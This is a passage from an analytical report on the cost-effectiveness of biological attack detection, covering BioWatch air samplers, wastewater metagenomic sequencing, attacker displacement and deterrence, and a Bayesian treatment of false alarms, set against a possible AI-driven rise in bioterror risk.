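The system misses four attacks in five, even though each condition has at least a 50% chance of holding and most have a much higher chance. A perfect laboratory would raise *s* only from 0.20 to 0.22. Adding enough samplers to raise the fourth probability from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise *s* to 0.30, but would cost more each year.

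The remaining steps concern the response, so they belong in *B*. Suppose officials acted in time after half of all detections, and prompt treatment then prevented a tenth of the deaths. Early warning would avert 5% of the loss on average, the figure used to calculate the example system's $50 billion. Also reducing *s* to allow for hesitant officials would count the same weakness twice.

The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011) reports that some health officials told its committee they would be unlikely to hand out drugs based on a BioWatch result alone and would wait for sick patients. The committee thought an alarm could still help if officials waited. They could prepare to distribute drugs and ask doctors to look out for early cases, which would shorten the delay once a patient's diagnosis confirmed the attack.

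Most of the field evidence on the laboratory step comes from false alarms. These alarms show that the equipment can collect and recognize genetic material in a real city, but not how likely a cloud released somewhere else would be to reach a sampler. They have involved only some of the listed organisms, so there is no comparable evidence for the rest.

The committee was most confident that early detection would save lives after a very large anthrax release. Anthrax spores survive well in the air, antibiotics can prevent the disease after exposure, and treatment becomes much less effective once symptoms begin. The committee found less information about the other agents and was less confident about them. So even an accurate *s* for one organism cannot be paired with a *B* estimated for another.

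### Known, altered and newly designed agents

AI could enable three broad kinds of additional attack. A person with little training might make a known agent that previously only specialists could make. Someone with more skill might change a known agent's properties. In principle, an attacker might also use AI to design an agent with no close natural counterpart. The next table gives a rough judgment of how well each type of detection system would perform against these attacks.

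| | Tests for listed organisms | Patient surveillance | Metagenomic sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known agent, less skilled attacker | Good for a large airborne release in a covered city, poor otherwise | Good once patients seek care, because doctors have tests for the disease | Good for an infection that spreads, once enough people have it |
| Altered agent | Uncertain, because a test may not recognize a changed organism | Finds the illness, but diagnosis may take longer | Good chance of showing a relative of a known organism |
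| New design | Very poor | Finds an unexplained group of patients, with no ready-made test | Can read the genetic material, but its meaning may be unclear |

A rooftop network like BioWatch would probably miss most of the attacks in Righetti's model, even if they used a known virus on its list. Its samplers need a large cloud, and these epidemics could grow from a few infections. Patient surveillance and wastewater sequencing have a better chance because they detect infections in people.

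An altered agent can reduce the value of detection without reducing the share caught. A laboratory test for a bacterium might still identify a drug-resistant strain, for example, but the usual antibiotics would prevent fewer deaths, so *s* would stay the same and *B* would fall. The committee that reviewed BioWatch wanted DHS to be able to update its tests quickly as new or engineered threats were discovered. That would help against a known threat, but the first attack with an unfamiliar agent could come before the update.

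Patient surveillance depends less on knowing which agent to look for, because people fall ill whatever the agent is. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council pointed out that better disease reporting cannot give an earlier warning than rapid environmental detection, but it can reveal an outbreak that BioWatch did not or could not detect, and help confirm one that BioWatch did detect. The committee's top priorities for improvement were faster diagnosis and better ways to spot related cases, such as laboratory comparison of organisms from different patients.

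How much weight each row of the table deserves depends on what AI can do in practice. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, argues that current tools can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses, but cannot invent wholly new ones or remove the need for laboratory supplies. Kaelber, who researches AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses move between species, concludes that the most important defense is the ability to counter epidemics of known viruses. If he is right, most of the added probability belongs in the first two rows, at least for the near future.

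### AI-designed viruses

The strongest evidence for the third row comes from *bacteriophages*, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published in Science in August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models to write complete phage genomes, with a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174 as their template. These *genome language models* are trained on genetic sequences in much the way that a chatbot is trained on text.

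The models produced thousands of candidate genomes, and the researchers tested about 300 of them. Sixteen yielded working phages, or about one in twenty. One of the 16 used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant branch of the phage family, so the models did more than make small changes to the template. The researchers also tested the phages against bacteria that had become resistant to phages of this kind. This is one reason the method interests doctors, since phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

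Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (2026) that the designs were still more than 90% similar to known phages and dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers deliberately used a model that had not been trained on viruses of plants or animals.

The experiment therefore does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people, or that a designer could predict how such a virus would behave. A laboratory can quickly test whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, but it has no comparable test for whether a virus would spread through a human population. The same uncertainty limits the chance of a large epidemic in Righetti's model.

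Biologists who commented on the work disagreed about how worrying it was. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University judged the risk to be lower than that from ordinary language models, because researchers must test the designs one at a time and most fail. He also doubted that the success rate would improve dramatically, because genetic data for training is limited. Víctor de Lorenzo was more concerned about the consequences if researchers extended the method from phages to viruses of animals and people. Both points can be right, because a low success rate is a serious obstacle for a lone attacker but less so for a well-funded laboratory that can afford hundreds of tests.

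How quickly models will improve is the largest unknown. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers do not know whether the first signs that a model can design viruses would come six months, a year or longer before full ability. They also do not know whether a model would need training data on a particular group of viruses or could work out their features from more general data. If it needs specific data, restricting access to it would be a useful safeguard. The phage results are older than their publication date suggests, because King and colleagues first released them in September 2025.

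The similarity to known phages matters more for detection than the novelty does. Sequencing software should easily recognize that a genome 90% similar to a known one is related to it. A set of specific tests might miss such a genome, because each test checks for only a few chosen stretches of genetic code. The phage work therefore strengthens the case for sequencing more than the case for detection in general.

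### How sequencing finds an unlisted organism

A standard laboratory test copies one chosen stretch of genetic code millions of times, so it can detect a trace of the organism carrying that stretch, but nothing else in the sample. With metagenomic sequencing, an analyst can decide what to look for after the sample has been sequenced.

A system can detect an unlisted organism in several ways. Some of the organism's reads (the short stretches the machine has read) may partly match a known relative. Software can also join overlapping reads into longer sequences, which are easier to identify. If the same unfamiliar sequence becomes more common week after week, it may belong to something spreading. A later section covers software that flags unusual sequences.

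Untargeted sequencing has already detected viruses that nobody was specifically testing for. *Untargeted longitudinal ultra deep metagenomic sequencing of wastewater* (2025) reports finding influenza C and the bird flu virus H5N1 this way. This supports the claim that sequencing can find viruses without a preset list of targets. Because both viruses were already in the databases, it is weaker evidence that sequencing would detect an organism unlike any on record.

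Broader detection methods are less sensitive. Sakkos, Saint-John and colleagues (2026) note in *Agnostic capture of pathogens for the detection and diagnostics of emerging threats* that only the more abundant organisms in a sample yield enough reads for software to join together reliably. Identification also depends on how complete the databases are, and dangerous microbes are difficult to tell from the many harmless ones. Detection is harder in sewage because human viruses supply very little of its genetic material. In the wastewater studies behind the next estimates, all human-infecting viruses together accounted for about 3 to 18 reads per million.

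### How many people must be infected first

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues calculated how much sequencing it would take to find a virus at a given stage of an epidemic (*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*). The Lancet Microbe has published the study (SecureBio, *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*).

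The researchers took 481 wastewater samples from four earlier studies and counted the reads from each of 11 viruses. They compared these counts with estimates of how many local people had each virus at the time. This gave the share of reads to expect from a virus when 1% of the population catches it in a week. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, this share ranged from about one read in 4 million to one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study.

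Grimm and colleagues counted a virus as detected once a laboratory had collected 100 reads from it. The first two columns below give the total reads per week needed to reach that threshold by the time 1% of people had been infected. The last column assumes one billion reads a week in a city of a million people, and estimates how many people would have been infected by the time of detection by scaling the published figures in proportion.

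| Source of the wastewater data | Norovirus, reads needed per week | SARS-CoV-2, reads needed per week | People infected with SARS-CoV-2 before detection, at 1 billion reads per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First California study | 870,000 | 1.7 billion | 17,000 |
| Second California study | 8 million | 430 million | 4,300 |
| Ohio study | 1.2 billion | 260 billion | No detection, even if everyone were infected |

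Norovirus, which causes vomiting and diarrhea, is much easier to find because infected people shed large amounts of it in stool. With the same billion reads a week, either California study implies that it would be detected before 100 people in the city had caught it. The Ohio study implies that about 12,000 people would have caught it by then.

Differences between studies matter as much as differences between viruses. The studies still differ after the researchers adjust for how many people were infected. Possible causes include rainwater and farm waste in the sewers, the time sewage takes to reach the plant, and how the samples were prepared. A city won't know whether its own system performs as well as the better of the California studies until somebody measures it.

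Detecting the virus when 0.01% of a city has been infected, rather than 1%, would require about 100 times as many reads. In a city of a million, that would mean finding it after 100 infections instead of 10,000. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so if infections doubled every four days, detection would come nearly four weeks earlier.

Those weeks determine whether sequencing adds anything to patient surveillance. Suppose one infected person in 20 needs hospital care. When 10,000 people have been infected, about 500 have needed or will soon need a bed, and doctors would probably have noticed a severe new disease already. At 100 infections, only about five people need hospital care, and doctors in different hospitals could easily mistake them for ordinary pneumonia cases. Late detection by sequencing is more useful for an infection that causes no symptoms for a long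 time, because doctors then have no sick patients to notice early on.

One way to increase sensitivity is to *enrich* the sample, using molecular probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues examined a commercial set of probes for about 40 respiratory viruses. In the two California studies, the probes cut the number of reads needed for SARS-CoV-2 at 1% from 1.7 billion to 24 million in one and from 430 million to 600 in the other. It is unclear why the reductions differed so much.

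Enrichment brings back part of the problem with lists, because the probes are made for known viruses. Their effect on other viruses was inconsistent. The share of reads from norovirus, which was not on the panel, fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other. Grimm and colleagues warn that a panel may make it harder to find an unexpected virus. A program could enrich some samples for known threats and sequence the rest without probes, but sequencing without probes would have the low sensitivity shown in the table.

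The estimates also cover few viruses. Influenza A, an obvious candidate for a pandemic, did not appear in any of the unenriched samples, partly because little of it was circulating at the time. The data came from sewage sampled between 2015 and 2022, and laboratories have improved their methods since then, so a current network's own measurements, where they exist, are a better basis for valuing it.

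### Attackers who observe and choose

An attacker chooses where to release an organism and which organism to use, and can take the defenses into account. Only the wind and the laboratory are outside the attacker's control. The chain of conditions nevertheless treats both choices as chance, as if the attack were an accident, with a 70% probability that the release happens in a covered city and an 80% probability that the organism is on the list.

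DHS made the same simplification in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006. It ranked 28 agents, 27 natural and one engineered, using an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at every step from the decision to attack to the death toll. Analysts use the same method to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the branches of the DHS tree, including the terrorists' choices of target and pathogen.

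A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised DHS not to base decisions on it until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee objected that the assessment treated the probability of each terrorist decision as independent of the damage it would do. Terrorists may choose a target because an attack on it would be disastrous, whereas the chance that a reactor valve fails does not depend on the consequences.

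Five members of the committee put the objection more sharply in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that the method would have made the attacks of September 11, 2001, look insignificant. Experts would have assigned a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the choice of airliners as weapons. Multiplying these by the expected deaths would have given a very small number, even though the hijackers chose both the target and the weapon deliberately.

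Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can be reasonable, because any one detailed scenario should have a small probability and the total over all scenarios can still be large. The more serious fault is that the probabilities stay fixed when the defenses change. If DHS doubled the number of covered cities in such a model, the simulated terrorists would still attack covered and uncovered places as often as the experts first assumed.

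Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, developed one of the alternatives. In their model, the defender decides what to invest in, the attacker decides how to attack, and the defender then responds with whatever is available. Chance still determines whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. An analyst solves the model by working backward, finding the attack that would do the most expected damage against each possible set of defenses, and then choosing the defenses for which that damage is lowest.

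The model calculates the attacker's choices instead of taking them as inputs. A planner no longer has to guess the chance that a terrorist would choose a covered city, but does have to specify what the terrorist wants, knows and can do. Parnell, Smith and Moxley illustrated the model with invented data, so their results show how the method works but don't estimate actual risk.

The approach is limited as a way to value detection because it assumes that the attacker finds the most damaging option, an assumption the National Academies committee called very conservative for the defender. Real attackers may know little about the defenses, or may prefer a method for reasons unrelated to the death toll. The committee suggested *red teaming*, in which people play the part of terrorists, partly to see how limited knowledge and unusual thinking affect attackers' choices.

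The other limitation is that the committee's proposed decision model leaves out how often terrorists attack. It can help estimate *s* and *B* for an attack someone has decided to make, but *p* still has to come from forecasts like those in the previous section.

### Displacement to other places and agents

An attack is *displaced* if a detection system leads the attacker to choose a different place or agent. Displacement can greatly reduce *s*. In the invented chain, halving the probability that the attack takes place in a covered city, from 0.7 to 0.35, reduces *s* from 0.2 to 0.1. The break-even probability then doubles from 1.1% to 2.2%, even though every sampler works as well as before.

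But *s* does not tell the whole story, because the attacker's second choice may do less harm. Suppose that an attack on a large city would kill 100,000 people and that sensors there would reduce the expected toll to 90,000. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible compares this with the best uncovered target:

- If an attack on the uncovered target would kill 60,000, the attacker stays with the large city and the sensors save 10,000 lives.
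- If it would kill 95,000, the attacker moves and the sensors save 5,000 lives.
- If it would kill 100,000, the attacker moves and the sensors save nobody.

The sensors reduce the harm from each attack by the amount they prevent where they are installed or by the difference in harm between the attacker's first and second choices, whichever is smaller.

A much better system could save lives without detecting anything. If sensors and a fast response cut the expected toll in the large city to 50,000, the attacker would prefer the target where 60,000 would die. The system would then save 40,000 lives by moving the attack, even though its share caught would be zero. A national government should count both the lives saved and the 60,000 deaths at the other target. The large city might ignore those deaths if it were paying for the sensors itself.

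Covering more places leaves attackers fewer unmonitored targets to switch to, but the added coverage may be worth less than the existing coverage. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council noted that smaller localities have fewer people to protect and that their health departments tend to have less expertise and capacity to respond. Their committee wanted a risk analysis before any expansion. That analysis would be incomplete if it used only the current probability of an attack on a small city, because protecting large cities could make attacks on small ones more likely.

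Attackers can also switch organisms, so adding a test to BioWatch's list helps most if the attacker's next choice would be much less harmful or much harder to make. Pathogen-agnostic detection gives an attacker less to gain by switching, an advantage that doesn't show up when systems are compared on sensitivity alone.

### Deterrence

Unlike displacement, which changes the form of an attack, *deterrence* prevents the attack altogether and so lowers *p*. In the example system, detection averts an average of $10 billion of the $1 trillion loss from each attack, while deterrence averts the full $1 trillion. If the system deterred just one potential attacker in 100, its expected benefit would roughly double and its break-even probability would halve to about 0.55%.

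Nobody has measured such an effect, and doing so would be hard because abandoned attacks seldom leave a record. The example system also gives an attacker little reason to give up, since it reduces the expected damage of an attack by only 1%. Someone willing to spend months preparing a mass killing is unlikely to abandon it over so small a difference, even if they could calculate it.

The case for deterrence is stronger when it rests on the whole defense. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States should make attackers doubt that a biological weapon would succeed, spread widely or bring them any strategic advantage. Its proposals include nationwide wastewater surveillance and metagenomic sequencing, better methods of tracing an attack to its source, and faster production of drugs and vaccines. *Newly created viruses are a warning*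 (Guerra, 2026) likewise calls for several layers of defense before AI-enabled weapons are clearly effective.

How much detection deters an attack depends on the attacker. A government has to consider retaliation, so the ability to trace an attack may deter it even if early warning would save few lives. A lone attacker who expects to die has less reason to fear punishment, but may still want the attack to work. Quick detection could discourage both if an effective response followed, but without that response it would mainly help investigators.

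Deterrence should therefore be counted as a separate and openly speculative benefit. Raising *s* to allow for it would be a mistake, because the system never has to catch an attack that was deterred. It would also be wrong to credit the sensors with the entire effect if most of it came from vaccines, police work or the threat of retaliation.

### Careless and well-advised attackers

AI could make the average attacker easier or harder to catch. In Righetti's AI scenario, most of the added attackers have less training than the biology PhDs who account for most releases at baseline. They may choose familiar agents, make mistakes that alert the police, or know little about how detection works. A list of known organisms would then remain useful for longer than we would expect from the most advanced design tools alone.

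Good advice from chatbots could offset this. A chatbot that can help a novice plan a project might also help with parts of the plan the novice would not have considered, depending on its knowledge and safeguards. Newer models already make fewer of the mistakes that misled novices in the Active Site trial, so attackers who rely on AI may become more capable without more training themselves.

The misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed are another reason not to assume that attackers will be careless. Whatever the scientists involved intended, their behavior shows that skilled users adapt to controls they know about. Such users are also the best placed to use AI to alter an organism.

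If the attacker starts an epidemic, their carelessness may make little difference to detection. BioWatch's samplers would probably miss it anyway, and whether wastewater sequencing detects it depends on how many people shed the virus and how much of the genetic material in the sewage the laboratory sequences.

Suppose that the example system catches 20% of attacks by careless people but only 5% of attacks by well-advised ones, and that AI adds one percentage point to a baseline of 0.3%. The system needs to catch 16% of the added attacks to pay for itself, so careless people would have to carry out about 73% of them. If they carried out half, the system would catch 12.5% and lose about $18 million a year.

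## What an alarm means when attacks are rare

A government deciding whether to buy a detection system cares about its results over many years, while an official who has just received an alarm has to judge whether that alarm is an attack. Both judgments depend on *p*, but a rise in *p* large enough to settle whether to buy the system may barely affect the official's judgment about a single alarm.

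The probability that an alarm is real is its predictive value, and the simplest way to find it is to count a year's alarms:

**predictive value = true alarms / all alarms = (p × s) / (p × s + F)**

If *p* is 0.3%, the example system produces an average of 0.003 × 0.2 = 0.0006 true alarms a year and ten false ones, so about one alarm in 16,700 is real. The experts' median for *p* is 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a written test. At that value, the system produces 0.003 true alarms a year, and about one alarm in 3,300 is real.

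That fivefold rise turns an expected net loss of $80 million a year into a gain of $40 million, which could justify buying the system. Yet each alarm is still more than 99.9% likely to be false. Even if somebody attacked every year, only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

GAO counted 149 BioWatch alarms from 2003 through 2014, about 12 a year, none of them linked to an attack. *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (CIDRAP News, 2012) cites a DHS official who had counted only 37 in 7 million tests by 2012. On either count, fewer than 0.01% of tests raised a false alarm, yet every alarm was false. We can learn little about *p* from this record, because 149 false alarms in a row would be surprising only if more than about 2% of alarms were real.

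Systems that test more people or places need even higher specificity. Kaplan, Patton and colleagues (2003), in *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors*, considered a program costing $139 million a year at $10 a test. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would produce 1,390 false positives a year. Even under favorable assumptions, it would have only a 26% chance of detecting an anthrax attack on 100 people within 25 days, by which time victims would probably have symptoms.

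Statistical surveillance of symptoms has the same problem. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, illustrates it with the United States' roughly 3,000 counties. If each county had only one false alarm every 1,000 days, the country would still have about three a day.

### Bayes' rule

The yearly count is an application of *Bayes' rule*, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has seen the evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

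**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if there was an attack, divided by its probability if there was none.

If *p* is 0.3% a year, the odds of an attack on any given day are about 1 to 122,000. The example system raises an alarm after 20% of attacks and on about 2.7% of ordinary days (10 out of 365). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.2 / 0.027, or about 7.3. Multiplying the prior odds by 7.3 gives 1 to 16,700, the same answer as before.

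A fivefold rise in a small *p* raises the posterior odds fivefold too. It does not change the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how the system behaves with and without an attack.

Alarms from one system don't all have the same likelihood ratio. Nearly all of BioWatch's false alarms involved tularemia, a bacterial disease, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012). Scientists familiar with the system suspected that it was detecting harmless natural relatives of the bacterium that causes the disease.

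Suppose that a common organism causes nine of the example system's ten yearly false alarms but is used in only a fifth of the attacks the system catches. At a *p* of 0.3%, an alarm for that organism has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of being real, while an alarm for any other organism has about a 1 in 2,100 chance. The second chance is about 36 times the first, a much larger difference than raising *p* from 0.3% to 1.5% would make.

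The likelihood ratio also changes with a system's specificity. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* found that specificity was not constant for five traditional outbreak-detection algorithms. An official who assumes constant specificity will trust some alarms too much and others too little.

### When a response is worth its cost

A very low predictive value does not mean that officials should ignore an alarm. If a step costs *K* and would avert a loss of *B* in a real attack, its expected benefit is the probability of an attack multiplied by *B*. The step is worth taking when that exceeds *K*, which gives a simple rule:

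**act if the probability of an attack is greater than K / B**

The table applies the rule to three steps with invented costs. It assumes that, if the attack is real, each step makes it possible to avert the example system's full $50 billion.

| Step | Cost | Probability needed | Justified by one alarm at *p* = 0.3%? | Justified by one alarm at *p* = 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $1 million | 0.002% | Yes (0.006%) | Yes (0.03%) |
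| Take wider precautions | $10 million | 0.02% | No | Yes |
| Begin a mass response | $5 billion | 10% | No | No |

One alarm justifies spending up to $3 million at the lower prior and $15 million at the higher one. AI could therefore change whether officials should take moderately expensive precautions, such as sampling across a city or preparing centers to hand out drugs. A precaution that only saves a few hours averts less than $50 billion in losses, so it is justified only at a higher probability of attack than the table shows.

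A government can be right to investigate alarms from a system it should not have bought. In the example, it is worth spending $1 million to investigate an alarm whenever *p* is above 0.1%, but the whole system is worth its cost only when *p* is above 1.1%. Between those values, officials should investigate alarms while the system is running, but the government would do better to spend the money for the system elsewhere.

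The rule also explains why soldiers tolerate more false alarms than cities do. Soldiers who receive a warning put on masks and protective suits, then take them off if the warning was false. Stephen Reeves, a retired general whose staff developed BioWatch's sampling technique, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the military can live with an occasional false alarm but that "You can't deal with that with the public." DHS has compared BioWatch to a smoke detector, which goes off for burnt toast as well as for fires. The comparison fits a decision to investigate, since checking the kitchen takes almost no effort, but it doesn't fit a decision to evacuate a city.

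A mass response triggered at a 10% probability of attack needs much more evidence. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the odds start at 1 to 16,700, further evidence must have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,850 to raise them to that level. If they start at 1 to 3,300, the ratio must be about 370.

These figures use the example's average *B*, which may include cases where officials hesitate too long. If prompt action averts $100 billion, as in the previous section, the mass response needs a probability of only 5%, and the required ratios are roughly half as large.

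### How officials weigh further evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a positive result from a second sampler in another part of the city has a ratio of 40, and finding live organisms on nearby surfaces has a ratio of 10. Together they have a ratio of 400, enough to justify a mass response at the higher prior. At the lower prior, officials would also need a third piece of evidence with a ratio of about five, such as a suspicious illness in a hospital. Raising *p* fivefold has the same effect on the decision as that third piece.

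In practice, officials make this judgment without explicit numbers. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Public Health's Perspective on the Role of BioWatch in the Decision-Making Process* (2014) describes a chart that health officials in the San Francisco Bay Area use. They consider a faint tularemia signal from one sampler unlikely to indicate a release, because the organism lives in the region. They become more concerned if other samplers or surface swabs test positive, concentrations are high, or people or animals have recently fallen ill.

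David Persse, Houston's health authority, had an hour to gather such information before a call with local officials, and a national call followed an hour later. Houston officials knew which samplers tended to pick up a local organism, and they compared results with wind, rain and temperature. That knowledge is one reason Persse was wary of automated sensors that would report only a positive or negative result.

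A positive laboratory result from a single sampler can't by itself distinguish between very different events. Colin Stimmler, who ran New York City's BioWatch program, said such a sampler might be at the edge of a large release, or a vendor might have set up a stall of animal hides in front of it.

Repeating a test adds less evidence than it appears to. During the 2002 Winter Olympics, a sample from Salt Lake City's airport tested positive for anthrax. Officials told Utah's governor, Mike Leavitt, that four retests had also been positive. If each retest had been independent and had a likelihood ratio of ten, the four together would have raised the odds 10,000-fold. But a fault in the sample or the test could produce the same wrong result every time.

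Leavitt put hazardous-materials crews on standby, without lights or sirens, while he waited for a final round of tests. The tests came back negative about three and a half hours after the first positive result, and nobody ever found the cause, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Rakeman (2019), in *Defending The Homeland From Bioterrorism*, told Congress that New York City's laboratory began repeating part of each positive BioWatch test in 2010, after an unacceptable increase in false positives. This repeat should catch an occasional laboratory error, but it would not help if the filter really held DNA from a harmless relative of the target. In that case, other evidence, such as live organisms or patients, is more useful.

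Evidence can also lower the probability of an attack. When tularemia alarms went off in Houston in October 2003, hospitals reported no cases, and after a week it was clear that the alarms had been false. The absence of patients means little on the first day, because victims would not yet have symptoms, but it becomes stronger evidence against an attack as the incubation period passes.

### Waiting for patients

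The health officials who told the BioWatch committee that they would wait for sick patients feared losing public trust if they took drastic action unnecessarily, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reported. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which would rush medicines to the site of an attack, told White House aides in November 2011 that they would not send them unless follow-up sampling and analysis confirmed the warning, according to the Los Angeles Times. When the newspaper investigated in 2012, no state or local official had ever ordered an evacuation or distributed medicine because of a BioWatch alarm.

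Umair Shah, the health director of Harris County, Texas, told Congress that "a laboratory positive is not the same as a public health positive" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Defending the Homeland from Bioterrorism*, 2020). He compared acting on an alarm alone to removing a patient's breast because of a spot on a mammogram, without further tests.

Waiting can be right even when the probability of attack is above *K / B*. Suppose a day of investigation would settle whether the attack is real, but would reduce the loss averted from $50 billion to $40 billion. Acting immediately gains an extra $10 billion if there is an attack and wastes $5 billion if there is not. The expected gain equals the expected waste when the probability of an attack is one in three, so officials should wait at any lower probability. If waiting would make the response useless, the threshold returns to *K /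 B*, which is 10%.

After a single alarm, the probability of an attack is far below both thresholds. If officials refuse to begin a mass response on that evidence, their decision is consistent with the calculation and doesn't show that they misunderstand the system. Waiting for patients to appear is harder to defend if other strong evidence arrives first. Persse estimated that detecting an anthrax release would give Houston about three days' notice before people started arriving in emergency rooms, and waiting for them would give up most of that advantage.

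How long confirmation takes therefore matters. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council estimated that getting more data from the environment and from patients would take one or two days. New York's laboratory director told Congress that military support teams could detect an organism's DNA in the field within two hours, but that no field test could confirm the result or show that the organism was alive. Hand-held tests had already misidentified suspicious substances in the city.

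Officials don't always use the waiting time well. In September 2005, filters from samplers on and near the National Mall in Washington showed signs of tularemia after a weekend when tens of thousands of people visited. Federal officials waited for more tests and decided not to ask doctors to watch for the disease, because they feared a panic. CDC scientists began alerting hospitals six days after the first results.

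Nobody became ill, but the delay would have been harmful in a real attack. Asking doctors to watch for a disease requires few resources compared with a mass response, and it can produce the clinical evidence that officials are waiting for. An alert to doctors would have been justified at a much lower probability of an attack than closing the Mall, unless the officials were right that the alert itself would cause serious disruption.

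### What false alarms cost

The evidence on the cost of false alarms is mostly descriptive, with few measurements. The 2005 incident put about 100 people on one conference call. In August 2008, an alarm at the Democratic National Convention in Denver occupied scores of officials for six hours on the day Barack Obama was due to speak to 80,000 people. If 100 people spent six hours on an alarm at $100 an hour, their time would cost $60,000. The example system's *k* of $1 million therefore allows for much more sampling and disruption than a conference call involves.

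A mistaken response could do much more damage. GAO listed closed transport systems and shopping centers, side effects in healthy people who take drugs, and wasted medical stockpiles. In New York, Rakeman warned of profound economic consequences, illness and deaths. Officials have responded cautiously to BioWatch alarms, so there is almost no direct evidence of how much damage a mass response to a false alarm would do.

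If one in 500 false alarms led to a $5 billion response, the average cost of a false alarm would rise by $10 million. The example system's yearly false-alarm costs would rise from $10 million to $110 million, and its break-even probability from 1.1% to 2.1%.

False alarms can also make officials less willing to respond to real ones. Jeffrey Stiefel, then the head of BioWatch, said in 2005 that a city that received a false warning would stop trusting the system, making it useless. Ned Calonge, Colorado's former chief medical officer, told the Los Angeles Times that BioWatch was wrong every time it went off. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council warned that repeated false alarms could lead to skepticism or complacency and delay the response to an attack.

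Nobody seems to have measured how much distrust reduces the loss averted, but the effect could exceed the direct costs. If the example system's false alarms made officials half as likely to act in time after a real one, *B* would fall to $25 billion. At a *p* of 1.5%, the expected benefit would fall by $75 million a year, compared with $10 million for investigating the alarms. But some skepticism about individual alarms is justified. It reduces *B* only if it stops officials from investigating or from acting on stronger evidence.

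Fear of false alarms can also reduce coverage. Federal officials shelved plans to expand BioWatch to the nation's airports because an alarm might empty terminals and ground flights. Attacks that those sensors might have caught could therefore go undetected.

Other officials were more positive. Paul Biedrzycki of the Milwaukee Health Department told CIDRAP News that the alarms had exposed gaps and improved response plans. At the workshop where Stimmler and Persse spoke, most panelists said they would still choose to have BioWatch in their areas, although several wanted more local involvement. Persse valued the working relationships it had created among local, state and federal officials. These benefits offset some of *k*, but planned exercises could provide many of them without a false alarm.

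### How sensitive the alarm should be

The operator of a detection system sets a threshold for how strong a signal must be to count as an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) found in simulations that when symptom surveillance detected a substantial share of outbreaks before doctors did, it also produced false alarms.

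A higher *p* justifies accepting more false alarms in exchange for greater sensitivity. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if the increase in *s*, multiplied by *p* and *B*, exceeds the cost of the additional false alarms. At a *p* of 0.3%, each extra percentage point of *s* is worth $1.5 million a year, enough to cover 1.5 more false alarms a year in the example system. At a *p* of 1.5%, it is worth $7.5 million, enough to cover 7.5 more.

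Suppose lowering the threshold would raise *s* from 0.20 to 0.22 and *F* from 10 to 16. The extra alarms would cost $6 million a year. Catching the extra attacks would be worth $3 million at the lower prior and $15 million at the higher one, so the change is worthwhile only at the higher prior. The lower threshold would also reduce the predictive value from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 4,800, so a setting that is better for the system as a whole can make each alarm less likely to be a real attack.

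AI justifies only a limited reduction in the alarm threshold. A lower threshold cannot catch an attack in a city the system doesn't cover or with an organism that isn't on its list, and each further gain in sensitivity usually brings more false alarms than the last. If the extra alarms also reduce trust, the best threshold is higher than it would otherwise be. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* concludes that including deaths, illness and costs in the evaluation makes it easier to identify the best method of signaling an attack. A comparison based only on detection and false-positive rates could favor a different method.

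The best setting also depends on where the sensor is. Stimmler said that even two false BioWatch alarms a year would be unacceptable in New York. Of the city's samplers, 60% were indoors, many in busy transit hubs. After an alarm there, people would immediately see investigators in protective suits, and officials would have to decide whether to close the building. His standard would be surprisingly strict if each false alarm cost $1 million, but it makes sense if these alarms would cost far more.

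A second stage of checking can make a sensitive first stage practical. *Acceptance Criteria Framework for Autonomous Biological Detectors* (Dzenitis, 2006) distinguishes false positives that only require a trained person to review the data from those that pass review and reach the officials who must act. The first kind is much less disruptive, so a city can tolerate more of them, provided that the review is fast and does not reject real attacks. Without good review, faster sensors could add to the burden of false alarms. According to a House Committee on Homeland Security (2019) statement, the trigger sensors in BioWatch's planned replacement would probably have a much higher false-positive rate and make the program more expensive.

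### Warnings of a specific threat

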